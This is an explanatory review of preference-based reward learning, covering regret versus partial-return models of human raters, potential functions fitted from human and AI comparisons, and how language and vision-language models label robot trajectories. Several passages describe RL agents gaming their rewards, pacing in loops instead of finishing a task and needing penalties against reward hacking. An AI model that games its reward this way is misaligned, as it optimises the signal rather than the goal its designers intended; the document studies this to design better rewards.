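In practice, the fitted advantages contain errors, which are harmless only if the highest advantage in every state is still 0. Comparisons of segments with equal length cannot determine whether a constant has been added to every advantage. Suppose the program adds 1.5 to every advantage in the corridor. Moving right then earns 1.5 and moving left from cell 2 earns −0.5, so an agent that treats the advantages as rewards gains 1 on every round trip between cells 1 and 2 and never goes to the goal. The greedy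 method still works because moving right still has the higher advantage.

In general, if any loop has a positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it, so it avoids ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the advantages with the greedy method in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

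Including segments that wait at the end of the task, with the reward for waiting fixed at 0, moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. Subtracting the highest value in each state would solve the problem completely if the labels followed regret. But if the labels followed partial return, the subtraction could change which policies are optimal, so Knox and colleagues don't recommend it.

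An advantage is also a poor substitute for a reward if the environment changes. If the goal moves to the left end of the corridor, a reward of −1 per move is still correct, but an agent that follows the fitted advantages would keep moving right.

### What this means for chat models

Knox and colleagues use the same argument to reinterpret how companies trained chat models such as ChatGPT. Raters compare single responses, and training then maximises the score of each response on its own, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response also affects later turns. An optimal advantage already includes those later effects, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct if the score is an optimal advantage.

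The training program is the same under both interpretations. The difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, because errors affect advantages and rewards differently. The argument offers a rationale for a common practice, but it isn't evidence about what chat raters do. It requires raters to foresee how a conversation would continue after each response, which is harder than seeing that a van is driving away from its destination.

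### Teaching raters to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Most of the experiments used the delivery game.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, one group saw each segment's partial return on the screen, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. This can't be done in a real application, where the reward is unknown, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In the second experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on other maps with feedback. A follow-up trained people in the delivery game and then asked them about a spaceship game with different rewards. The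 third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers that agreed with each model when it was used without noise.

| Intervention | Partial return: control group | Partial return: influenced group | Regret: control group | Regret: influenced group |
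|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more answers than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 result with new participants. Regret's lead also left less room for improvement, which may be why the regret question had no clear effect.

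Fatigue is another likely reason regret training failed to carry over to the spaceship game. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations than those who had learned to calculate partial return.

Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. The answers shifted towards regret, but not significantly towards change in expected return.

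When people's answers agreed more closely with a model, the learned rewards were usually better, but not always. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, yet the partial-return model learned poor rewards from their answers because the data contained too few pairs in which one segment ended early. Adding 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels improved the results considerably.

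### Does this measure preferences or shape them?

If a designer uses these interventions to teach raters which answers are correct, the answers may reflect the designer's views more than the raters' own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people turn their judgements into answers, not what they value. They also point out that no question is neutral. Raters asked "Which path do you prefer?" must decide for themselves whether to judge results or decisions, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one will misinterpret their answers.

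This reply is convincing for a question that tells people what to judge, since someone asked about decision-making can still apply their own standards of a good decision. It is less convincing for training with feedback, because the program that marks answers as right or wrong needs a reward function. Practising in a different game, as in the spaceship experiment, reduces this problem because the feedback isn't about the task the designer wants to learn about.

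The experiments can't show that people's values stayed the same, because the participants had been taught what everything in the game was worth and had few values of their own that training could change. Their opinions of the rules suggest that some training goes against people's judgement. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in the delivery game rated the partial-return rule at 4.2 and the regret rule at 6.3. Many of those trained on partial return were giving answers they did not fully agree with.

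The groups were also small. In the training experiment, the researchers replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group for failing comprehension or attention checks, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The final groups may therefore have differed in more than their training. For a real task with no known reward, a fairer test would be to show raters the trained agent's behaviour and ask whether it is what they wanted.

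## How is a potential function learned from comparisons?

A potential function gives each state a score, so labellers can compare single states instead of segments. They usually judge which of two states is closer to completing the task. The Bradley-Terry fit is the same as for segments, except that it uses each state's score, Φ(s), instead of each segment's sum of rewards.

If a labeller prefers each cell in the corridor to the one on its left 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores for neighbouring cells are 1 apart. Setting the score of cell 0 to zero gives the cells scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

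A training program can use these scores in three ways. It can reward the agent with the score of each state it reaches, reward it with the change in score at each step, or add potential-based shaping to an existing task reward. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the change in score as the whole reward, with labels from language models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) introduced VLM-PBRS, which adds shaping to a task reward, with labels from VLMs.

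### What a single state leaves out

Comparing single states suits a potential function, which depends only on the state. It also avoids part of the credit-assignment problem, because each label concerns the difference between the scores of two states rather than a sum over many steps.

But a labeller who sees only single states cannot judge how the agent reached them. A robot that sets a cup down gently and one that slams it down may end in the same state. Some tasks also end where they began. A robot starts and finishes a backflip standing upright, so by the time it lands it has lost any score it gained during the flip. This matters more when the score has to define the task than when it serves as a potential, because a potential is used alongside a separate task reward, which can still reward the flip.

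Images leave out even more, since one frame doesn't show which way an arm is moving, and a fixed camera may not show whether the gripper is touching a handle. Labellers can also reasonably disagree about which of two states is better. In Müller and Kudenko's example, one robot has moved an object closer to its goal but lost its grip, while another has made less progress but still holds the object firmly. The right label depends on whether progress or control matters more.

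### Three ways to use the same scores

Let the agent start in state s₀ and be in state s_t after t steps. If the reward is the score itself, the return is the sum of γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t) over all steps. If the reward is the plain difference, Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_(t−1)), each state's score counts twice. It has a weight of γ^(t−1) when the agent arrives and −γ^t when the agent leaves one step later. These weights don't quite cancel, and what remains is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). In a task that never ends, the return is therefore

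−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t), for t ≥ 1.

The agent's policy does not affect the first term. The sum in the second term is the return under the direct score, multiplied by a positive constant. Plain differences therefore rank policies exactly as the direct score does. Without termination, they give no more protection against a wrong score than the direct score does, although the smaller and more varied rewards may be easier to learn from.

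If an episode ends, however, the agent never leaves its last state, so that state's score keeps its full weight of γ^(T−1), where T is the number of steps. The total is the same as if the agent had stayed there forever. The direct score, in contrast, adds nothing after the end, so an agent that finishes gives up all later reward.

The table shows the discounted returns from cell 3 at γ = 0.9, with scores of 0 to 4. The agent can either move to cell 4 and finish or pace between cells 2 and 3 forever. The last row adds a task reward of 1 for reaching cell 4.

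| Reward | Finishing | Pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 4 | 24.7 |
| Plain difference in score | 1 | −0.53 |
| Exact shaping terms alone | −3 | −3 |
| Exact shaping terms plus the task reward | −2 | −3 |

Under the direct score, an agent that maximises its return never finishes, even though the scores rank every cell correctly. Plain differences solve this problem.

Exact shaping terms can't define a task, because with a potential of zero at the goal they cancel to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, which is −3 here. Plain differences can favour some policies over others because they leave out γ and keep the goal's score, but this also removes the guarantee that a wrong score cannot change the optimal behaviour. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it a "semantic trap" when an agent pursues rewards for intermediate progress at the expense of the task.

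### Plain differences as the whole reward

Lin and colleagues tested plain differences on six simulated tasks. Three were grid worlds in which the agent had to find the key to each locked door in a building and reach a target. The building had no locked doors (NoLock), one (Lock) or two (MultiLock). The other three were control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Inverted Pendulum), reaching a point with an arm (Reacher), and making a one-legged robot hop forward (Hopper).

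Four older language models (GPT-4, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama-3) read text descriptions of two consecutive states and judged whether the second was an improvement. The researchers collected labels on 2,500 to 6,000 pairs for the grid worlds and on 1,000 pairs for each control task. Consecutive states suit this method because the reward depends only on the difference between one state and the next. But the program has to sample the pairs before training begins, which is easy in a simulator and harder with a real robot.

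The table shows how accurate the labels were on 1,000 pairs in the grid worlds, measured against a hand-written rule. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy of the scores fitted to those labels.

| | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLock | 69% → 77% | 76% → 89% | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Lock | 54% → 55% | 65% → 74% | 89% → 97% | 98% → 98% |
| MultiLock | 58% → 66% | 60% → 66% | 90% → 96% | 99% → 99% |

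The fitted scores were always at least as accurate as the labels, and often more accurate. A network that assigns one score to each state can't reproduce labels that contradict each other, so it averages out some of the errors.

The high accuracies also depended on help from the prompt. An earlier version of the study, *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), includes the prompt for MultiLock. The prompt lists the order in which the agent must pass through the six rooms and works through an example using distances. The language model therefore only had to check moves against a known route.

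With labels from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents trained on plain differences learned the grid worlds faster and reached higher final rewards than all the other agents compared, including those trained on the direct score or on a hand-written reward for reaching the target. With one label per pair from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no method learned Lock or MultiLock. On the control tasks, plain differences were usually about as good as the alternatives or slightly better.

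The main exception was Hopper, where the direct score did better with labels from the two weaker models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, in which they asked about the robot's speed, leading these models to prefer ever faster movement. Another possible cause is that, under the formula for episodes that end, plain differences treat a robot that falls over at high speed as if it had kept that speed forever, so they hardly discourage falling. The direct score can make staying upright worthwhile, because a robot that falls stops receiving it.

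Both kinds of reward also needed a penalty to prevent reward hacking. The researchers subtracted a constant from the reward at each step in every task except Reacher, which had a penalty on force instead. In Lock, several values of the constant kept the agent from learning with the direct score, but the choice of constant mattered much less with plain differences.

The corridor shows why the direct score is so sensitive. From cell 3, the return is 4 for finishing and 24.7 for pacing. A penalty of c per step lowers these returns by c and 10c respectively, so finishing becomes better only if c is above 2.3. If the fitted scores were twice as large, the penalty would have to double too. Pacing still has the higher return if the scores are shifted to a mean of zero, as Lin and colleagues did for the direct score. With scores of −2 to 2, the return is 2 for finishing and 4.7 for pacing. With plain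 differences, finishing has the higher return even without a penalty.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Random mistakes shrink the gap between two scores but do not reverse it. Suppose one state is clearly better, and the labeller gives the wrong answer in 40% of comparisons, purely at random. The better state then wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts the scores

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

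apart. A labeller who chose correctly 95% of the time would produce a gap of 2.94. The smaller gap still has the right sign, and this holds for any error rate below 50%. If the labeller would prefer the better state with probability p, and a share e of the answers is then flipped at random, the probability becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

With e = 0.4, the lead over 50% falls to a fifth. An agent rewarded for differences in such scores can still follow them, since shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change the best policy. The scores are less useful if a fixed penalty per step outweighs them.

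This calculation assumes enough labels for the averages to settle. With one answer per pair, 40% of the labels favor the wrong state. With ten independent answers per pair, the majority favors the wrong state in about 17% of pairs and the right state in 63%, with ties in the other 20%. The network can correct some of the remaining mistakes by combining labels from pairs with similar states.

Lin and colleagues tested this in MultiLock with simulated labels, made by adding random errors to correct ones. At 60% accuracy, agents trained with one label per pair earned almost no reward, while agents trained with ten labels per pair did almost as well as possible. Each average is over only three runs. On four of the tasks, they used labels from Mixtral, and agents also learned faster and earned higher rewards when Mixtral was asked five times instead of once, most clearly in Lock.

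Repeating questions also helps when the reward is a plain difference in scores. Lin and colleagues prove that as a labeller's answers about two states approach an even split, the states' fitted scores converge. The reward for moving between them then approaches zero, so the agent gets almost no signal where the labeller has no consistent opinion. If the score itself were used as the reward, the two scores would also converge, but the agent would still receive that score in either state.

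*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extended the method to teams. If one agent makes a good move while its teammate makes a bad one, a labeller who compares the team's situation before and after has no clear answer. Lin therefore asked a language model to judge the move from each agent's point of view, and fitted scores that could reward the agents separately. In a task where two agents had to trigger two switches to open a door, they learned optimal teamwork from four simulated labels per pair of situations at 80% accuracy, but failed to learn the task from one label per pair at 70% accuracy.

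None of this helps if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a labeller in the corridor ranks neighbouring cells correctly, except that it always prefers cell 3 to cell 4, perhaps because it mistakes the goal for a wall. If the fitted gaps are all 1, the scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2. Under plain differences, finishing from cell 3 gives a return of −1 and pacing gives −0.53, so the agent never finishes. This labeller is right about three of the four neighbouring pairs, an accuracy of 75%, yet a labeller with random errors and an accuracy of only 60% would have led the agent to the goal.

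Asking the first labeller ten times would produce the same wrong answer ten times, which makes the wrong score look more certain. The success with simulated labels at 60% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a real model with the same accuracy. The benefit of repeated queries depends on how many of the model's errors change between them. The gain from asking Mixtral five times suggests that some of its errors changed.

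*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies labelling errors that depend on what a trajectory contains. In simulated control tasks, some of these errors greatly worsened the performance of a leading method designed to cope with noisy labels. A method with no protection against noise did better in most settings. The paper also found that language models' labelling errors resemble this kind of noise more than randomly flipped labels.

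### Adding a learned potential to a task reward

VLM-PBRS keeps a task reward, so systematic errors can slow learning but can't change which policies are optimal. Müller and Kudenko tested it with simulated robot arms on seven tasks. Four came from Meta-World (opening a door, a window and a drawer, and pressing a button), and three came from the cluttered Franka Kitchen environment (opening a microwave, switching on a light and turning a burner knob). The task reward was 1 at each step when the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise.

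Training started with 10,000 steps of exploration without labels. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program drew 20 random pairs from the images collected so far and asked a VLM in which image the goal was better achieved. A run of a million steps used about 5,000 labels. Ten labels per round worked about as well, but five were clearly worse.

A network fitted to these labels can output any number, f(s). The program turns it into a bounded potential:

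Φ(s) = λ × logistic(f(s)), with λ = 0.9,

and sets Φ to zero in terminal states. Outputs of −2, 0 and 2 become potentials of 0.11, 0.45 and 0.79, so the order of the states stays the same.

The bound matters when a task ends at the goal with a reward of 1, because it keeps the last step's total reward, 1 − Φ(s), at or above 0.1. In the corridor table, the last step had a total reward of −2, which would slow learning. The bound mattered less in the seven robot tasks because the agent could stay at the goal and earn 1 at every step.

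The discount factor was 0.99. Like PEBBLE, the program recomputes the rewards of all stored steps whenever it retrains the network, so it always uses the same potential function for the states before and after a step.

Discounting creates a small problem when progress is slow. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the shaping term is negative if the potential rises by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ in one step. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.79, this threshold is about 0.008. A robot that moves a door very slowly towards its goal is therefore penalised at each step, even though the potential ranks all the states correctly.

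### How accurate were the image labels?

Müller and Kudenko used Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) as the labeller for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) for the kitchen. Both are small VLMs that run on a single graphics processor. To check them, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from runs by expert policies and had the VLM compare each image with itself and with every other image in both orders. They compared its answers with a reference ranking based on the object's distance from its goal, breaking ties by the gripper's distance from the object. Always choosing the image in the same position would give an accuracy of 49.5%. The accuracies below exclude answers of "no preference".

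| Task | VLM | Label accuracy | Share of labels favouring the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Ovis2 | 59.4% | 81% |
| Window | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 94% |
| Door | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Drawer | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 75.3% | 40% |
| Burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 41% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 56% |

Ovis2 had a strong position bias. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased labeller would have favoured each position equally often. Position bias is less harmful than a preference for the wrong kind of state. If the order of the images is random, a labeller that always picks the second one prefers each state half the time, which pulls the two states' scores together. The useful information comes from the answers that depend on what the images show.

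The counts imply that when Ovis2 did choose the first image, it was right about three times in four on the button task and more than four times in five on the window task. On the door and drawer tasks, it was wrong more often than right. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer and the door's odd handle were unlike anything in the model's training data.

The 10,000 labels per task are less evidence than they seem, because all the images came from two to four runs. The images also showed expert behaviour, whereas during training the VLM mostly received images of a robot that was still learning, so its accuracy may have been different then.

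### Did the potential speed up learning?

Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with three alternatives. The first was the task reward alone, which is sparse because it is zero until the robot succeeds. The second was a hand-designed dense reward based on exact distances. The third was RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that fits a score to a VLM's labels and uses that score directly as the reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F's score.

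With the sparse reward alone, a run either reached the goal by chance and then improved quickly, or never reached it and earned no reward. VLM-PBRS had higher average returns than the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly higher on the door and drawer tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. On the button and window tasks, all VLM-PBRS runs came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. In the kitchen, learning was slower and less reliable.

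On the button task, VLM-PBRS also learned faster than the agent with the dense reward, even though only 59.4% of the checked labels were accurate. The dense reward was not potential-based and may have favoured worse behaviour, so the result may be due as much to flaws in that reward as to the quality of the labels.

RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. On the door and drawer tasks, RL-VLM-F did worse than the sparse reward, while VLM-PBRS did not. Both methods used the same VLMs and prompts. The main difference was that RL-VLM-F used the fitted score as a reward and VLM-PBRS used it as a potential. This is good evidence that inaccurate labels do less harm when the score is used as a potential, although each result averages only five runs.

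The comparison with the sparse reward is less controlled because the replay buffers differed in size. Agents trained with the sparse or dense reward kept up to a million steps, while those trained with the two VLM methods kept only the latest 200,000. A smaller buffer discards old failures sooner, so recent successes make up more of the agent's training data. The smaller buffer could account for part of VLM-PBRS's lead over the sparse reward.

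### Why did completely wrong labels help?

Müller and Kudenko isolated the effect of label accuracy by replacing the VLM on the door task with a scripted labeller that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. They ran each setting 20 times. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60% accuracy and above. When most labels were wrong, the agents tended to do worse than the sparse baseline at first, because the potential drew them away from the goal. They later overtook the baseline, even when every label was wrong.

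The shaping theorem explains why these agents could still learn the task, but not why they learned it faster than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping made exploration more efficient even when it pointed in the wrong direction. Their 2025 paper had already described how this can happen. Until the agent finds the goal, its only rewards are the shaping terms, which add up to about −Φ(s) from any state. This sum is negative because the potential lies between 0 and 0.9, but an untrained network typically predicts values near zero. These predictions are too high, which pushes the agent to try more actions, as Q-values that start too high do. The effect requires only a positive potential, so it doesn't depend on whether the labels are right.

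With the sparse reward alone, every action gives zero reward until the first success, so the agent has no such reason to vary its behaviour. After a success, the misleading potential matters little, because with γ = 0.99 staying at the goal is worth up to about 100, compared with at most 0.9 for the potential. Finding the goal once is the hard part, and anything that makes this more likely can raise the average return.

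The different replay buffers could also explain some of the gain. An experiment with a constant potential and equal buffers would separate these causes, since a constant potential encourages exploration but contains no information from labels. Without that experiment, the small gains on the door and drawer tasks are not evidence that Ovis2's labels were useful. The difference between 60% and 100% accuracy in the scripted experiment is better evidence that labels matter, because those agents differed only in their labels.

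### Measuring progress instead of ranking states

A comparison shows which of two states is better, but not by how much. Tan and colleagues trained a VLM to estimate how much progress was made. People marked the key moments in videos of successful runs, and the program spaced the frames between them evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The VLM receives the states before and after a change and estimates progress as a share of the remaining distance. Going from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, covers half of what is left. These estimates always keep the total between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated errors in plain differences can push it outside that range.

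The resulting progress estimate serves as a potential for true shaping. After the researchers adapted the VLM to a new task with one demonstration, a real robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. Tan and colleagues also guard against false progress estimates in unfamiliar situations. The VLM estimates progress once from the start and once from the goal, and the program largely ignores a new estimate if the two disagree. This check helps because misleading guidance would slow the robot's learning, even though shaping preserves the optimal policy.

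### Keeping the score out of the reward

A fitted score can also guide an agent without being part of its reward. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, asked people which of two states was closer to a goal and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. Their method, HuGE, uses the scores only to choose where to explore. The agent returns to a state it has already visited, preferring states that seem close to the goal, and acts at random from there.

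The policy learns from the resulting trajectories without using the human labels. If a run ends in an unintended state, the program treats that state as the goal, so the run becomes an example of how to reach it. Wrong labels can send the agent to explore the wrong places, but they don't change what counts as reaching a goal. A setting controls how strongly the choice of states depends on the scores. At its lowest value, the agent is equally likely to pick any visited state, so it can still make progress if the labels are useless.

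This allowed Torne and colleagues to use occasional answers collected over the internet from more than a hundred untrained people, and to train a real robot as well as simulated ones. The method suits tasks that consist of reaching a particular state. It can't teach an agent to prefer a smooth route over a rough one, because the policy is never trained on the labels and the goal doesn't specify the route.

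## How do AI models label trajectory comparisons?

An AI labeller judges each segment only through text or images that represent it. Its errors can come from that representation, the model's reasoning or the instructions in the prompt.

### One pair, step by step

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, describe two runs from the Meta-World task of opening a door. The robot fails in both, but its gripper moves steadily towards the handle in run A and not in run B. A typical program labels such a pair in six steps:

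1. It chooses what the model sees. This can be a caption, a list of positions and actions, the final image, several frames, or an image with the robot's path drawn on it.
2. It states the goal in a sentence or two. Here, the robot should open the door.
3. It asks the model to analyse how well each run serves the goal.
4. It asks for a label ("run A", "run B" or "no preference") and extracts it from the reply.
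5. It either discards pairs without a preference or counts them as ties.
6. It may ask again with the runs in the opposite order and check whether the answer changes.

For this pair, the result depended on the first step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, returned no preference when given frames from the two runs, but chose run A when given the numerical positions of the gripper and door.

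### Motif and RL-VLM-F

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an early system, used the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 to label comparisons in the dungeon game NetHack. The game prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages without access to the screens or the player's actions. It first summarised its knowledge of NetHack and analysed both messages, then chose one or neither.

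The program searched each reply for a label, queried the model again if it found none, and dropped the pair after a second failure. When the two messages were identical, it recorded a tie without querying the model. Ties stayed in the data and counted as half a vote for each message, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

The fitted reward depended only on the message, so an agent might have kept triggering the same message. To discourage this, Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward by a power of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. With an exponent of 1, the third appearance earns a third of the original reward. They also set rewards below a threshold to zero to reduce the effect of labelling errors.

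An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. On tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, agents trained with Motif made progress, while agents trained on the task reward, with or without a standard bonus for novelty, never succeeded. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured events that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, which makes the fitted reward similar to a value function. Motif added this reward directly to the game's reward instead of using it as a potential, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that errors in it leave the optimal policy unchanged.

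RL-VLM-F (2024) applied the same idea to robots, using a vision-language model (VLM) to compare pairs of single images. It calls the VLM twice for each pair, first to write an analysis of how well each image meets the goal, and then to choose a label based on that analysis. It discards pairs for which the VLM gives no preference.

### Scores, embeddings and reward code

AI models can also produce rewards without comparisons. A VLM can score each image. An embedding model, which turns images and text into lists of numbers, can measure how closely an image matches a description of the goal. A language model can write the reward function as code.

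The available studies favour preference labels over direct scores, embedding rewards and reward code. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) found that RL-VLM-F, which uses preference labels, did better than direct scores and two kinds of embedding reward on every task tested. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a language model's preference labels to train four-legged robots to do backflips, which neither hand-written rewards nor rewards written by a language model achieved.

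In both cases, the researchers who reported the advantage had developed the preference method. The results may also depend on the task. Code is a natural choice when the goal is easy to measure, but it has the same problem as any written reward when the goal is hard to define.

### Errors from the input

A final image leaves out how the robot moved, such as whether it reached a drawer directly or after a long detour, and a better prompt can't recover that information. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path on the final image. It records the gripper's position at every step and uses the camera's known position and angle to calculate where each point belongs in the image. The line starts bright yellow and gets darker, so it also shows the direction of movement.

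Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the simulator's true reward. Drawing the robot's path raised label accuracy from 68% to 84% for runs with nearly identical end states. It also improved accuracy for runs that differed more, but the gain was smaller. The drawn path doesn't show how firmly the robot gripped an object, and objects in front of the robot can hide parts of the movement.

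With VARP, success rates on the robot tasks rose from below 50% to around 80%, but the better labels may not explain all of this gain. VARP also changes the reward model's loss by subtracting a multiple of the fitted return of the agent's current behaviour. Singh and colleagues intend this to prevent high rewards for unsuccessful behaviour, but as written, the term raises the fitted reward for whatever the agent does, whether or not it succeeds.

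In LAPP, a language model labels raw numerical sequences of states and actions, which can show timing that a still image leaves out. Jian and colleagues used LAPP to control a robot's gait and rhythm and to teach backflips.

However, a problem that is obvious in an image can be hard to detect from coordinates. In another pair from the door task, the gripper touched the handle in one run and the hinge side of the door in the other. GPT-4o chose the correct run when it saw the frames, but called the runs equal when it read the coordinates.

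PRIMT therefore has GPT-4o judge each pair of runs twice, once from the numbers and once from selected frames. The program selects the first and last frames, and those in which the robot almost stops, changes its motion abruptly or starts a new phase of movement. If the two judgements differ, the program gives more weight to the one from the frames when the frames look very different, and to the one from the numbers when one run is much less smooth than the other.

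PRIMT measures smoothness by calculating how much the change from one step to the next varies. If a gripper passes through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, it moves by 1 each time, so the measure is 0. If it passes through 0, 2, 1 and 3, its moves are 2, −1 and 2. Successive moves then differ by −3 and 3, so the measure is the average size of those differences, 3. PRIMT applies this calculation to all the state and action values together.

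To test these rules, Wang and colleagues collected expert human labels for 200 pairs from a button-pressing task. Image-based labels were generally more accurate when the frames differed more, and number-based labels when smoothness differed more. They measured accuracy in 20 groups of about ten pairs each, so the exact accuracies are uncertain, but the overall trend supports choosing between images and numbers for each pair.

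Sending GPT-4o the numbers and frames together worked poorly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined input was too much for the model to process well. In tests on two tasks, agents also did worse when the program chose the judgement with the higher confidence instead of using PRIMT's rules.

### Errors in reasoning

A labeller can have all the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on comparisons of trajectories from an agent that moved around a 10 by 10 grid and earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at the goal. The prompt explained this rule, named the goal cell and listed the cells visited in two trajectories. When both trajectories reached the goal, the model only had to count the steps each spent there and choose the trajectory with more.

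Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they could not count the visits accurately. GPT-4.1, which could run code, was given the same prompt, and its labels agreed with the true reward on all 100 randomly chosen pairs. In a sample reply, ChatGPT used a short Python program to count 68 visits in one trajectory and 71 in the other, and chose the second.

This is strong evidence that an AI labeller can do the task, since a labeller with an error rate above about 3% would be unlikely to get 100 answers right. It is weaker evidence that code made the difference, because GPT-4.1 differs from the Qwen models in other ways. The prompt also called for a direct decision, which may have made the smaller models less likely to count step by step. For a goal this precise, a script could label the comparisons without an AI model.

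In other reasoning errors, the model invents an outcome. In another pair that Wang and colleagues describe, only one robot opened the door, but GPT-4o concluded from the coordinates that both had. The input included the positions of objects, so the model may have misread information it was given.

Asking a model to label the same pair more than once can catch mistakes that vary between answers. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced RL-SaLLM-F, which gives a language model trajectories as text and double-checks its labels to reduce randomness. Asking again with the trajectories in the opposite order also exposes position bias, which was severe in one of the small VLMs that Müller and Kudenko tested.

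Suppose a labeller tends to favour the first run it sees. It is right 90% of the time when the better run comes first, but only 50% of the time when the better run comes second, so its accuracy is 70% when the order is random. If it labels each pair in both orders and its errors are independent, it is right twice for 45% of pairs, wrong twice for 5%, and gives contradictory answers for the other 50%. Discarding the contradictory pairs leaves half of the pairs, with an accuracy of 90%.

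The check can't detect a mistake that the labeller makes in both orders, such as treating a closed door as open. If a labeller always picks the second run, the check discards every pair.

PRIMT also asks the model several times in random order, but it takes the majority answer. Its confidence in that answer is normally the average of the answer's share of the votes and the mean stated confidence in those votes. If run A gets four of five votes with a mean stated confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. The score is still high if the model repeats the same mistake with high confidence.

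### Pairs without a clear answer

"No preference" can mean that two trajectory segments are equally good or that the labelling model can't tell which is better. Only the first meaning gives information about the reward. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, used one label for both and discarded the 44% of pairs that received it. Counting those pairs as ties would have made the learned scores more similar for segments that may not be equally good.

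Choosing pairs that are easier to tell apart can reduce the number of unclear answers, and it made GPT-5's labels much more accurate in the DAPPER experiments. Creating better trajectories to compare can also help, since an agent's early runs are mostly failures.

In RL-SaLLM-F, the language model writes an improved version of a trajectory, and the program labels it as better than the original without further checks. This assumes that the model can write good movements as lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues found that RL-SaLLM-F learned slowly at first on robot tasks with many state and action variables, which they attribute to this assumption.

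PRIMT has the language model write a program that moves the robot through a sequence of planned steps. Running the program from different starting positions produces trajectories that are easier to distinguish from the agent's early attempts. PRIMT labels these trajectories like any others, without assuming they are good. When Wang and colleagues removed this part, agents learned more slowly at the start but eventually performed about as well.

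PRIMT also uses the language model to work out which steps deserve credit. Once it has a clear preference, the model edits a key step of the better run to make it worse, for example by delaying the gripper, and checks that it now prefers the original. The program then adds a term to the reward model's loss for the edited step,

ln(1 + e^(r_edited − r_original)),

where r is the fitted reward at that step. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison of single steps. At the steps that the model did not edit, a second term penalises any difference in reward between the two runs.

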